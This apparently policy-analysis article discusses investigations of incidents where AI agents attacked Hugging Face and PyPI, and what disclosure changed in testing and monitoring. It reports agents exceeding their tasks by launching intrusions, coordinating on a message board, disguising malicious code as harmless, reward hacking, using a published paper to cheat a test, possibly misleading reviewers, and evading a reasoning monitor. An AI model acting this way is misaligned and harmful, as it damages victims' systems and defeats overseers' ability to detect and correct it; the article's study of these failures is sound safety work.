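METR and Redwood had more access than most outside reviewers get, but OpenAI set the terms. Three researchers spent six days at its offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI is therefore the only source for much of the evidence about training. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

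OpenAI let the researchers come back twice when they found gaps. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, and by their third visit they had nearly all the transcripts from agents that had used the main board. Without the later visits, they would have known much less about agents that had used the board but not taken part in the attack.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The researchers said they could not rule out that the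 model had misled them deliberately.

METR also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. This was sensible for security, but it meant METR could not do as Anthropic did and alter a transcript to see how the model would respond. METR's account of the agents' motives therefore relies heavily on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July. METR's account is somewhat more reliable, because hundreds of agents wrote similar things to one another and acted accordingly. A regulator could require developers to preserve a secured copy of the model for investigators.

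METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. One LessWrong reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic has given METR broader terms for its own incidents: an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information.

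All of these findings come from two companies, mostly from hacking tests run with the usual filters off. The same outside partner built the environments for all four of Anthropic's intrusions. Agents that misbehave while writing software or handling customers' accounts may do so for other reasons.

### What confidential reports would have lost

OpenAI's first post in July explained little about its agents' motives, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A confidential report to a state agency would have done so only if the agency had passed on a warning.

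The longer accounts allowed Anthropic to test OpenAI's view that reward hacking in training contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, with a task that an agent could not complete honestly and a message board carrying notes from other agents. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%. This result supports OpenAI's view, and it comes from a competitor with no obvious reason to help OpenAI's case. Because the simulation made the hacking easy, it measured the models' willingness to attack rather than their skill.

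If developers had shared the same details only through a confidential exchange, academics would not have seen them, and nobody outside the exchange could have noticed that OpenAI and METR disagreed about motives and about altered records.

Publishing a detailed report could help criminals as well as put victims' data and unrepaired systems at risk. OpenAI expects criminals to copy and refine the use of cooperating agents. Attackers probably gain more from the technical steps than from learning that agents cooperated or kept working on impossible tasks, so a developer can leave out many of those steps and still explain the behaviour.

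AI models may also read these reports. OpenAI's agents used the published paper about their test to plan how to cheat on it. A future model could learn from an incident report what monitors look for, or recognise a simulation based on a famous case and behave better than it otherwise would. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some test scenarios private.

### Changes in testing

Anthropic's standard pre-release testing now includes three kinds of simulation: a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, tasks that a model can complete only by breaking out of its environment, and the Hugging Face scenario. Anthropic is also adapting its tests to cover impossible tasks, runs of thousands of turns, and groups of agents. OpenAI now plans to test models for misalignment even if it uses them only internally, and to set thresholds for intervening when a model starts to misbehave during training.

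The companies would probably have made many of these changes after their own incidents even if they had published nothing. Anthropic's Hugging Face scenario is the clearest case of one company changing its tests because of what another disclosed.

The reports are also relevant to how developers should monitor agents. OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and is extending them to training and testing. Such a monitor would have worked well on the Hugging Face attack, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But a similar monitor at Anthropic missed the PyPI attack. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results. A developer that had read only OpenAI's report might reasonably have relied on the reasoning alone.
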